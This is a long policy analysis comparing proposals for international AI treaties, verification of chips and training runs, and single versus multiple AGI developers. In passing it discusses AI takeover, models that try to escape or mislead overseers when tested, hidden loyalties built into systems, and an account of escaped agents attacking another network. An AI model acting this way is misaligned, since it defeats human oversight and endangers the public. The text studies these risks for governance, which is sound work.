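He thinks leads in AI don't last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. It shrank even though American companies had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as Chinese ones, and almost twelve times as much private investment in 2024. Researchers change jobs, companies publish their models, and matching an older system gets cheaper every year.

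Those figures probably exaggerate how far the gap closed, since scores on an easy test converge once everyone does well. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* uses Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Seven months is too short to build a lasting national advantage in most technologies, but it might be long enough if the leader's AI systems were improving themselves. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, and the disagreement is mostly about whether it would.

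Abiri also offers evidence that good rules cause little delay. After Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration collect fees from drug companies and set it fixed deadlines, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision got authorization 40 percent faster than usual. China regulates its developers too, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while officials assessed it.

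These examples show that companies move faster under a well-run regulator than under a slow one, but not that they move faster than they would with no regulator. They also don't apply to rules meant to cause delay. A compulsory waiting period like the one Amodei proposes slows a company however efficient the regulator is. And China's assessments deal largely with political content, so they don't show that Chinese companies face comparable rules on catastrophic risk. Abiri's argument is therefore good for tests, audits and incident reports, but much weaker for limits on speed, which need a similar commitment from the rival.

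On security, he argues that a country that races without safeguards hands its adversaries the same dangerous abilities a few months later, and gives up the tools it would need to control very powerful systems. This gives each country a reason to regulate even if the other refuses, and to expect that the other might agree.

### What four proposals would require

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which developers could keep training large models only under certain conditions. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set a threshold of computing power and revise it as the technology changed. An institute would examine each model above the threshold several times during development, and private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable,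 the state would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military projects as well as companies.

The institutes would have to be convinced that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, which is a hard standard to apply. Britain's institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Strict examiners might therefore block almost every model, while lenient ones would have to approve models they don't understand. The proposal also leaves enforcement to each state and lists no penalty for a government that lets its own favored company continue without approval.

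Scholefield and colleagues discuss a plan by Robert Trager and others in which an international organization certifies states that enforce common standards, and certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. These restrictions would put much more pressure on a small exporter than on a country with a large home market.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to stop progress toward superintelligence, for decades if necessary. Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so even that would be over the limit. Companies could keep using their existing models and building narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis.

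MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an Executive Council that would decide unanimously, with the United States and China as its first members and a technical body to do the daily work. A state accused of a breach would have five days to answer. If the council confirmed a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. Any member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could act on its own, and as a last resort could use narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks. The council would review afterward whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

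The treaty's weak point is that its council must decide unanimously. While the council has only two members, it can't find that either has broken the treaty without that member's own vote. In a dispute, Washington and Beijing would have to rely on the sanctions and threats already available to them. They would have better evidence, though, because inspectors would have seen the data centers.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that each government first regulate its own developers, with risk assessments and eventually approval before the largest training runs. An international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would check that these national systems met a common standard. States without a certified system would be barred from importing advanced chips under an agreement modeled on the Nuclear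 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The paper also proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies to carry out frontier training runs.

A state that broke the rules would lose its supply of new chips but keep the ones it had. That would hurt most countries badly. China is the main exception because it can make some chips itself, and Abiri reports that American export controls led Chinese companies to stockpile chips, rent computing power abroad and speed up their own designs. The scheme would be quite effective at keeping new countries out of the race but rather poor at restraining China, which is already the second-largest competitor.

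Forethought's convention would start when AI came close to an intelligence explosion, the burst of progress that recursive self-improvement might cause. In MacAskill's (2026) version, published in *Idea*, technical benchmarks would define this threshold and a panel of experts would confirm when AI had reached it. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development for one month at that point and to invite other countries to draft treaties.

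A one-month pause would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead, so an American government could accept it much more easily than a long halt. If the experts choose the date well, it should also be a good time to bargain, because the danger would be obvious but no country would yet be far enough ahead to ignore the others. But the United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years of intermittent negotiation to reach their 1991 agreement on nuclear missiles, so governments that wanted a treaty in a month would need to arrive with most of the text written. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) concedes that enforcement and technical details might not work in practice.

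### Counting the chips

All the proposals that limit training measure it in computing power, because chips are easier to monitor than ideas. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in this supply chain, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Inspectors at a few factories could record every new chip and track it to its buyer.

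Existing chips are harder to track, and the risk depends on how many chips inspectors miss. If a country has a million of Nvidia's H100 chips and inspectors find 99 percent of them, 10,000 remain hidden. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, perhaps half that during real training. At the lower rate, the hidden chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days and complete a training run a hundred times larger in under eight months.

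Scher and colleagues think a voluntary count of chips would not be enough, because each side would assume the other was hiding some. Inspectors would therefore compare customs records, company reports, electricity use and intelligence, and encourage whistleblowers. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible method, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then in-person inspections, and lastly monitoring devices inside the chips.

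### Watching data centers

Once inspectors have located the chips, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Scher and colleagues would require owners to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, into a monitored facility. At half speed, a cluster of 16 would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but could do a run of 10²² in two weeks. Owners of clusters this small could therefore break the approval rule without anyone noticing.

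A hundred such clusters could reach 10²⁴ operations in two weeks if they trained one model together over the internet without losing speed. The chips would cost about $50 million, a small sum for a government. Such training is difficult, and the draft treaty restricts research that would make it easier.

Inspectors in a monitored facility mainly need to tell training from ordinary use. They could limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training needs fast connections more than most other work does. They could also send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the challenge doesn't reveal the content of the chip's work. Until tamper-resistant devices can do this reliably, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access.

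### Inspecting a training run

For a training run between the two limits, MIRI's summary describes a procedure much like a license. The developer reports its code, data and the number of operations it expects to use. Staff of the technical body study the material at the developer's own secure site, so that copies don't leave it. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run. They can ask for data from the model at agreed points during training and stop the run if something alarms them.

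Both governments would learn a lot about each other's methods this way, and Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. They would accept this because the treaty stops everybody from using those methods at scale. Having Chinese inspectors in American laboratories, or American inspectors in Chinese ones, would be a much bigger problem under a looser treaty that let the race continue above the threshold. Such a treaty could limit inspectors to the short answers that embedded evaluators might give competitors.

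### Improvements nobody can count

Better algorithms are the easiest thing to hide. They need no factory, and a researcher can carry one out of the building in their head. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the limits in their draft would need to shrink at the same rate:

| Years after signing | Operations needed to match a run of 10²⁴ today | Chips equivalent to a cluster of 16 today |
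|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

In a little over four years, a training run equivalent to one that the draft bans today would need fewer than 10²² operations, and so would not require approval. By then inspectors would need to monitor machines much weaker than a single H100, including ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, as much as nearly two years of ordinary improvement.

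The proposed treaty would also forbid research on much more efficient training methods. To check compliance, each government would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows, since these would be evidence of forbidden research. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so detecting violations is not hopeless.

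Enforcing a treaty may be getting harder, however. METR attributed much of Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 to help from AI, and a government can't rely on interviewing people if AI systems do the research. Scher and colleagues say that once AI can automate much of its own development, a treaty would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Their draft treaty concentrates on training, so it becomes less likely to work the longer governments wait.

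Restricting research is also the part of the plan that most harms free inquiry, and Scher and colleagues say it is normally a bad idea. A shorter treaty could do without it. If the goal were to slow the race for two years instead of twenty, the limits could be lowered once a year and still catch most large training runs.

### The record of arms control

The closest precedent for these limits is START, the 1991 missile agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It had detailed technical rules and sophisticated inspections, and it survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. Russia suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START, in 2023, accusing the United States of breaking the terms, and that treaty has since expired. Good inspections helped the two countries trust each other's numbers, but didn't keep them in the agreement once relations broke down.

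The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members and gets much of the credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three are known or widely thought to have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, reversed the decision, and left in 2003. Iraq ran a secret enrichment program beside its declared sites while it was a member, and inspectors discovered the program only after the 1991 Gulf War.

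Inspection has had mixed results with chemical weapons. By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, used sarin again in 2017, according to investigators from the organization that enforces the convention. Members can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a country they suspect of cheating, and MIRI's draft copies this power. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although several governments accused others of cheating. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the government that demanded it and clears the suspect.

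The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted that Moscow had violated it. Laboratories are small, and the same equipment can be used to make medicines or weapons.

An AI treaty would depend on monitoring both large data centers and algorithm research. Satellites can find data centers and inspectors can count them, as with missile silos, but algorithm research is more like biology, where arms control has its worst record. Scher and colleagues hold an AI treaty to a stricter standard than the NPT because they regard one superintelligence built by one outsider as comparable to a large nuclear war. By that standard, a treaty with the NPT's four failures would have failed completely. Someone who mainly wants to slow the leading companies would judge it more favorably, because restraining those companies would give everyone more time for safety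 work even if the treaty missed a few weaker programs.

### How the limits would end

Most people who want to limit AI expect the limits to end one day, but they have thought much less about how to end them than about the limits themselves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines nine earlier treaties and protocols on arms and the environment and finds that none sets out conditions under which it would no longer be needed. Instead, they mainly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave. For AI, the paper suggests raising the computing limit in steps, and it compares ways to decide when to take each step.

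A fixed end date for the treaty is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it isn't tied to whether AI has become safe. Companies that expect the treaty to lapse could also spend its final years preparing to race. An absence of accidents is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be training the more dangerous models, and a group that wanted to keep the limits could stage an accident. Progress in safety research and in society's defenses is the most accurate guide but the hardest to define, and governments might not accept an expert panel's verdict on it.

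The list includes a global AI project because rivalry is one of the reasons for having limits. If several developers want to slow down but can't because they fear their competitors, a joint project removes that competition. Its members could decide together how much of its effort went to safety, keep restrictions on it, and leave everyone else under the old limit. Governments could easily see whether such a project existed, so the paper rates this condition high on verifiability.

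It rates the condition only medium on accuracy, because creating a project doesn't make AI safe, and low on sovereignty and precedent. The project might become more powerful than any of its members, and few governments would want to create one, so making it a condition for ending the limits could keep the limits in place indefinitely. If a particular country had to take part, it could stop the limits from ending by staying out. Scher and colleagues also list a globally monitored project as one possible condition, alongside years of success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse.

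The paper's own recommendation doesn't depend on a central AI project. The limits would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing them. If members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer offers a partial precedent. Its members first committed to research and agreed on binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement would need its limits from the beginning, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

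Members could also leave after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data center took to build. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, during which the other members are allowed to make sure that the departing state can't build superintelligence. The shorter period protects members against an outsider who catches up, while the longer one protects them against each other. With a seven-month gap between the United States and China, twelve months would be long enough for the country that was behind to catch up before the other could legally resume, so a nervous American president might break the treaty.

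### Washington and Beijing

Through 2025, rivalry between the United States and China mostly kept both governments from accepting binding limits. Abiri recounts that the United States rejected global pauses and strict limits because it expected authoritarian competitors to ignore them, and preferred chip export controls and voluntary agreements among allies. China endorsed general principles of responsible development but opposed any framework that might contain its progress. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023, but its only binding commitment is to meet again.

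MIRI suggests that the two governments work toward its treaty in stages. They first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips and research at home. They then open secure channels between senior officials for AI and cybersecurity, and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They agree to verifiable limits after they have tested the inspection methods together.

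A channel between officials could prevent a disaster even if it never led to limits on AI. If American agents escaped a test and attacked a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Beijing would need to know within hours that no one in Washington had ordered it. The channel wouldn't slow anyone down, though. Advance notice of training runs would do a little more, since each side could check the notices against satellite images and power use. Talks would directly address racing and coordination only if they produced common limits and inspections.

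### An agreement without a joint project

A treaty can serve the same purpose as a joint project for as long as it holds everyone below a limit. During that time, nobody can race past the limit, each government has some evidence that the others are complying, and nobody makes new attempts at the most dangerous systems. The members don't have to build anything together. Scholefield and colleagues explicitly decline to exempt an international research institute from their rules.

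Several of the reviewed proposals would instead concentrate the largest training runs in one central project. A treaty draft by Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ operations for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ operations for a multinational consortium. The four-institution scheme also ends with most frontier training in one allied partnership, which would eventually absorb the remaining projects.

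Proposals to limit AI training tend to lead to a single central project because a limit doesn't settle who may eventually train. If inspectors can tell safe training runs from dangerous ones by the time governments consider raising the limit, governments can raise it for every developer that passes, so several can continue. If inspectors can't, raising the limit for five developers would again allow five sets of possibly dangerous runs, and governments will be tempted to allow only one developer. They could also keep the limit where it is, but pressure to use the technology would grow every year.

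The inspection system would make a joint laboratory easier to set up, because American and Chinese officials who already approve each other's training runs, read the code and work in the same buildings would supply much of the staff and experience it needs. An agreement between states can replace an international project at first, but it may later turn into one unless its members invest in tests good enough to license several developers.

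## What seems to need a single controller

Proposals that begin with rules for many developers often end with one body in charge, and people disagree about whether such a body is an alternative to a single project or a version of it. Aaron Scher, who wrote the comment comparing AI projects to draws from an urn and later co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, expected government regulation of competing developers to go badly. He thought successful regulation might as well be called centralization, because one process would decide who could train which models, when, and by what methods.

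Davidson uses "centralized" only for a monopoly on pre-training. He expects the best decentralized arrangements to include enforced safety practices and approval of new training runs, but he thinks they would still differ in an important way from giving one project sole control of an extremely powerful technology.

Each of them defines the word by the danger that worries him most. Scher wants fewer risky attempts, and a regulator can prevent an attempt by refusing permission just as well as a monopoly can by deciding against it. Davidson worries about power. A regulator can refuse, delay or stop a training run, but it has no frontier model and no researchers or chips to build one. A corrupt regulator could favor one company or extort another, while a corrupt AI project could put superhuman systems to work for itself.

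The number of organizations that train frontier models and the number whose consent they need can therefore vary separately:

| Arrangement | Who trains frontier models | Whose consent they need |
|---|---|---|
| The United States today | Several companies | Mostly nobody else's |
| Approval body | Several companies | One regulator's |
| Manhattan Project model | One government project | One government's |
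| Forethought's international project | One project | For major decisions, the United States and several allies |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Nobody, above the limit | A council that must be unanimous |

A task can need central control without needing a single AI project, if one authority could do it while several companies kept their own models. Five tasks seem especially hard to do that way.

### Keeping model weights from a capable state

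A state that steals a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, as anyone can with a model whose weights are public. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research institute RAND that, without government help, nobody may be able to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

Scher thinks it is much easier to steal from several developers than from one, because some care less about security and a thief can pick the weakest. In his made-up example, a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing from a single project. Against three companies it must split its effort, so its chance against each falls to a third, but its chance of succeeding against at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent. The example assumes that the three companies have equally capable models. Scher calls that a bad assumption, but adds that anyone who wants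 several developers in order to balance power is already relying on it.

A single project would probably get the government's best protection, but the government could protect companies too. Hadshar expects the government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and perhaps the fifth. It could also set a very high standard and leave the companies to pay for meeting it, since they would have a strong commercial reason to do so. But outsiders may find it hard to audit whether a company has met the standard.

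If government protection cut the chance of theft from any one developer to 10 percent, a single project would face a 10 percent risk, three companies a combined 27 percent, and five companies 41 percent. But in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a single project would attract more attacks, possibly before its defenses were ready. Founding it would signal to China that the United States considered AGI decisive. If the extra attacks doubled the project's risk to 20 percent, it would lose most of its advantage over three companies.

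A merged project might not be a smaller target either. Hadshar imagines three laboratories with 100 employees each, which the government merges and expands to 1,000 people to beat China. The new project has one security system instead of three, but more than three times as many people to bribe or trick. She and Davidson conclude that centralizing would probably do more to stop less capable thieves than China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

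Protecting AI developers against attacks by states therefore needs one authority that sets the security standard, supplies help that companies can't buy, and tests the defenses by trying to break in. It doesn't need a single developer, but it is a good reason to have three developers instead of ten.

### Stopping every training run at once

If one developer discovers that a training method produces systems that try to escape, and its competitors use the same method, every run that uses it should stop within hours.

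In a single project, that takes one decision. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that the least careful competitor would gain from it. In her design, any member of the technical staff can halt a training run by telling a duty officer, who has no contact with the model and so can't be persuaded by it. The employee might have an hour to justify the halt to the project's auditors and risk monitors. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board decides whether to resume. The president can also order a halt, but only through the duty officer, because the data centers would have no outside connection to carry a remote shutdown command.

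She borrows part of this from Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. She notes that a saboteur could also pull the cord, and thinks requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour would reduce that danger.

Several companies could use almost the same procedure. Each would have its own duty officer, and a regulator would be able to order all of them to stop. The regulator could reach five companies as quickly as one with a system like CRITIC, another of her precedents. The US government uses CRITIC to send urgent intelligence to all recipients at the same time, overriding less urgent traffic. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Officials still practice with it and aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

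It is less certain that all five would obey. If each independently has a 95 percent chance of stopping promptly, the chance that all five do is only 77 percent. At 99 percent each, it is 95 percent. Regular drills, criminal penalties and a power to cut off electricity would help, but the legal power to order a shutdown has to exist before the emergency, as it would if California adopted the shutdown orders in its November report. An emergency shutdown needs one authority that can stop every developer, and having only one developer would make that authority's job easier.

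Companies may be harder to stop for a year than for a night. Scher points out that AI companies raise money on the promise of large future profits, so a long pause could ruin them. A government project could keep running on its budget. Scher would like Anthropic to prepare by building income that doesn't depend on more powerful models, such as by selling cheap, weaker models or safety tools for other AI companies. He also wants it to make sure its investors accept the risk of a long pause. A regulator could require every frontier developer to have such a plan, much as large banks must plan for their own failure.

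Hadshar and Davidson warn that if the United States centralized development in order to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a larger lead. Halting training in another country takes a treaty and inspectors, whether a government regulates its own developers or runs a national project.

### A lead to spend on safety

A developer that is far ahead has time to stop and test its systems, so making American development faster could reduce racing later. Hadshar and Davidson call this somewhat paradoxical. A single project could gain such a lead by pooling all the West's computing power.

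In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. He would accept getting AGI sooner in exchange for more control over when development stops and starts. One reason, given in a footnote, is that once AI systems can do research themselves, they can do far more safety work than people can, so a month of delay after that point would be worth more than a month before it.

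The estimate behind MIRI's draft treaty gives a rough idea of the lead. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a training run three times larger gains a year over a rival relying on better algorithms alone, and a run ten times larger gains about two years. A rival that was also adding chips would catch up sooner.

The lead might not appear at all. China could pool its own computing power, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. It could also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. A merged project would have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. Hadshar tentatively agreed with a reader that centralizing was more likely to slow American development than to speed it up, but said she could change her mind if the project had much more computing power than any one company.

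Rules can make better use of the existing American lead. An American company that pauses now has to worry about another American company a few weeks behind it. If a regulator makes them all pause together, the lead that matters is the one over China, which Epoch AI has put at about seven months. The companies can use those months for safety work, but pausing together can't lengthen the lead.

Of the five tasks, a very large pooled training run is the strongest case for a single developer, because dividing the chips among companies would prevent a run of that size. Even then, the monopoly could be temporary. Companies could form a joint venture for one run and each keep a copy of the model, though every copy would need the same protection against theft.

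### Safety work that inspectors cannot see

A single project has no domestic competitor, so its staff have less reason to save effort where inspectors aren't looking. This advantage is substantial because it doesn't depend on detection.

The project's leaders would still have trouble telling whether its systems were safe. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board vote before pre-training, after it, before internal use, and whenever a model is to get access to more data, systems or computing power. Technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. Going ahead would take a supermajority. She doubts that anyone can make a watertight case for a very advanced model before training it, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A model that can tell when it is being tested could mislead the board as easily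 as it could mislead an outside inspector.

She also expects an organization to favor people who give less worrying estimates of risk. Her project would therefore have an audit team and a separate team that only estimates the danger. An employee with a technical objection could take it to a panel required to settle it, and someone else could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous.

Most of these safeguards come from industries with many operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees 54 nuclear power plants, is the precedent for the panel for objections and her closest model for a board with binding authority. Other precedents come from airlines, carmakers and construction sites. If the safeguards work across dozens of plants and factories, a legislature could require them of five AI companies.

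One authority could also make the companies evaluate their models on the same schedule. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would evaluate its models six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

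Companies sometimes let outsiders test a model, then change it before release in ways nobody else can check. Scher suggests cryptographically secured records that prove which version the testers examined and what the company did to it afterward. These records can show that a company altered a model, but not how hard its staff looked for hidden goals.

So regulators can require many developers to follow the procedures a single project would use, but they can't reproduce its lack of domestic rivals. How much that lack helps depends on the project, since its teams could still compete with one another and its leaders would still see China as a rival.

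### A leader nobody can catch

If AI systems start to build much better successors, the first developer to reach that point might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Hadshar and Davidson think outside oversight and compulsory sales of access and weights could reduce this risk to a very low level.

Rivals could buy models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of the leader's best one, so their lag would shrink as progress accelerated. If the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold in a year, rivals can buy the equivalent of its best model from a year ago. If recursive self-improvement brings tenfold growth in a month, they can buy the equivalent of last month's. This works only if sales keep up with training and rivals have enough chips to use what they buy. Even a one-month lead might be long enough for the leader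 to win. Each sale also gives thieves another place to steal the weights from, so a regulator would have to choose between spreading the weights to prevent domination and guarding them against theft.

A single project wouldn't prevent one developer from pulling ahead of everyone else, because its purpose is to put one developer ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how such a project could become a de facto world government without anyone intending it. Whoever governs the project decides what its AI systems obey. If those systems quickly become superintelligent, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, and disarm other powers without a fight. It could then choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to do so.

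A private company is the least likely to become a de facto world government, because its own government starts out with much more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over. That is a good reason to keep the developer and the state apart, so each can check the other. Forethought nevertheless thinks the possibility of a de facto world government makes a government-led project more desirable than a private one. Shareholders and boards have no experience of governing political power, and AI systems that answered to a chief executive would probably make that person an autocrat. The government would also probably step in at the last moment anyway, in a hurry and without its allies.

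Both arguments can be right, since a company is less likely to win outright but would be a worse ruler if it did. Which one matters more depends on whether the government notices in time that a developer is becoming too strong to regulate. The SAFE AI Act would allow an authority to limit how fast any developer may advance, but the authority would have to act before that happens.

Forethought has also explored a much smaller monopoly. An international project would have sole control of only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, while anyone could develop AI for forecasting or ethical deliberation. Forethought's draft treaty applies a similar idea to training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Members could still carry them out with the project's approval, subject to checks that their models couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. MacAskill isn't sure that developers can separate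 the abilities this way. Writing good software is a large part of AI research and also one of the main things customers pay for.

### What goes wrong when there is only one

A single project would concentrate power by taking over resources now spread among competitors and leaving fewer outside experts able to spot its mistakes or abuses. Hadshar and Davidson are especially worried about secret loyalties, hidden biases that make an AI system serve its developer or a small group. Such a system might give advice that subtly favored the group, or contain a hidden command that only the group knew. With several developers, more people would have the skill to find these loyalties. But fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to rush and skip the checks that would prevent them.

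If a single project controlled AI, everyone else would probably have worse AI. Competing companies have to sell good models, or customers will go elsewhere. A monopoly could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best for its own use.

The project would also be closer to the government. Hadshar and Davidson observe that there is only one president, and an administration can involve itself much more deeply in one project than in five. The project would gain access to the state's other powers, and the state would lose an independent source of information about AI. They think this combination increases the risk of a coup.

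The law could help by forbidding the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in media companies, and by letting many firms adapt and sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson object that these limits would be policies that the people in charge could reverse, whereas a company with competitors must keep serving customers to survive. They ask what would stop a project that already had huge power from ignoring its checks and balances.

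Hastings-Woodhouse does not address concentrated power in her proposals, though she thinks it deserves serious attention and notes that a few technology companies already have a great deal of it. She would limit the board to judging technical safety and leave strategy to others. She describes how a president might create the project without a new law. The Defense Production Act lets the executive direct scarce supplies to national defense, so a president might be able to claim the necessary chips and in effect ban frontier training elsewhere. Lawyers dispute whether the act goes that far. A project created this way would start with fewer limits than one that Congress designed.

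China might respond to a central project by speeding up its own work or putting more effort into stealing the weights. Countries that feared permanent subordination might cut corners on safety or attack data centers. Regulated companies could provoke some of the same reactions if they were about to build superintelligence, but other countries would be less likely to mistake a state project for ordinary commerce.

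### Forethought's tentative verdicts

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing would probably be harmful overall, and they think no one should be very confident that it would be good. They think a single project would do little to reduce the risk that AI takes over, because China would race harder and governments could feasibly regulate racing among Western companies even without one. They also think it would do little to help the United States win and would concentrate power to an extreme degree.

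Some proponents of regulating many developers list ways they could be wrong. The government might be able to secure one project but not several. Regulation of a field this young might fail. China might not have enough chips to respond to a central American project, in which case the American lead would grow and racing would ease. The proponents might also have missed a reliable way to limit a single project's power.

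Hadshar and Davidson's verdict also depends on their estimate that a misaligned system has a less than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter and add 3 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. For someone who puts the takeover risk at 8 percent, the project would lower it by 2 points, which is less than the dictatorship risk it adds. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 40 percent would expect a 10-point reduction, and would choose the single project while agreeing with Hadshar and Davidson about everything else. This comparison treats the two outcomes as equally bad, but Hadshar is not sure which would be worse, and thinks some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

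MacAskill leans the other way. He thinks an international project would be beneficial mostly because it would have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time, and would keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A monopoly would let the project pause for a few months at a time, favor helpful uses of AI over dangerous ones, and secure the model weights more easily. A coalition should be less likely than a single country to turn authoritarian, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks.

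His main hesitations about the plan are that it is novel, that it could lead to slower and worse decisions, and that it could concentrate power. He thinks well-regulated companies might be better on the last point. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan, because he now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to solve alignment. Both changes make a monopoly less valuable. The interview summary *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* presents the multilateral project mainly as a safer alternative to an American one, and not necessarily as the ideal path.

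### How an international monopoly would work

Forethought's project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. Its founders would be the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that China might join as an ordinary member.

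The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15 percent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive 10 percent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent to other governments, companies and individuals. Only governments could vote. The United States could settle everyday matters alone, but major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need five others to agree.

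The founders' agreement is an important safeguard because the voting shares could shift. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the count left out their nonvoting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent, just over two thirds. The plain-English treaty attached to the plan mentions only the two-thirds vote and not the founders' agreement, so a government that adopted the text as it stands could give the United States control over everything.

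MacAskill also wants physical protection against an American takeover. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut the data centers down. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder part of the decryption key, so nobody could use the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. This protects stored copies better than a model in use, because chips normally need the decrypted weights to run a model. He admits the United States might refuse the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

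The United States might join to secure its chip supply and to share the cost, which he estimates could reach $1 trillion for the largest training run by the end of the decade. The other countries could also threaten to withhold the machines that chip factories need. He thinks such threats would become believable only if governments expected AGI very soon.

A permanent arrangement would replace this temporary one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues that people will design better institutions after more thought and with AI's help. But by then the project might be the most powerful organization in the world, and its members would be renegotiating with the government that held most of the shares.

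### One trainer and several sellers

The training-only project is meant to provide a monopoly's safety without its commercial power. In one detailed version, the project pre-trains models and may train them further only for its own work, including checking for catastrophic risks and building AI agents to help with its research. The law bars it from everything else, and more than five companies sell the models and test for the risks of particular uses.

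The project couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or spend its profits on political influence, and it would have no Western rival in pre-training. The companies would compete to give the public good products. Without its duty to share models close to its best, however, the project might give the companies only much weaker ones.

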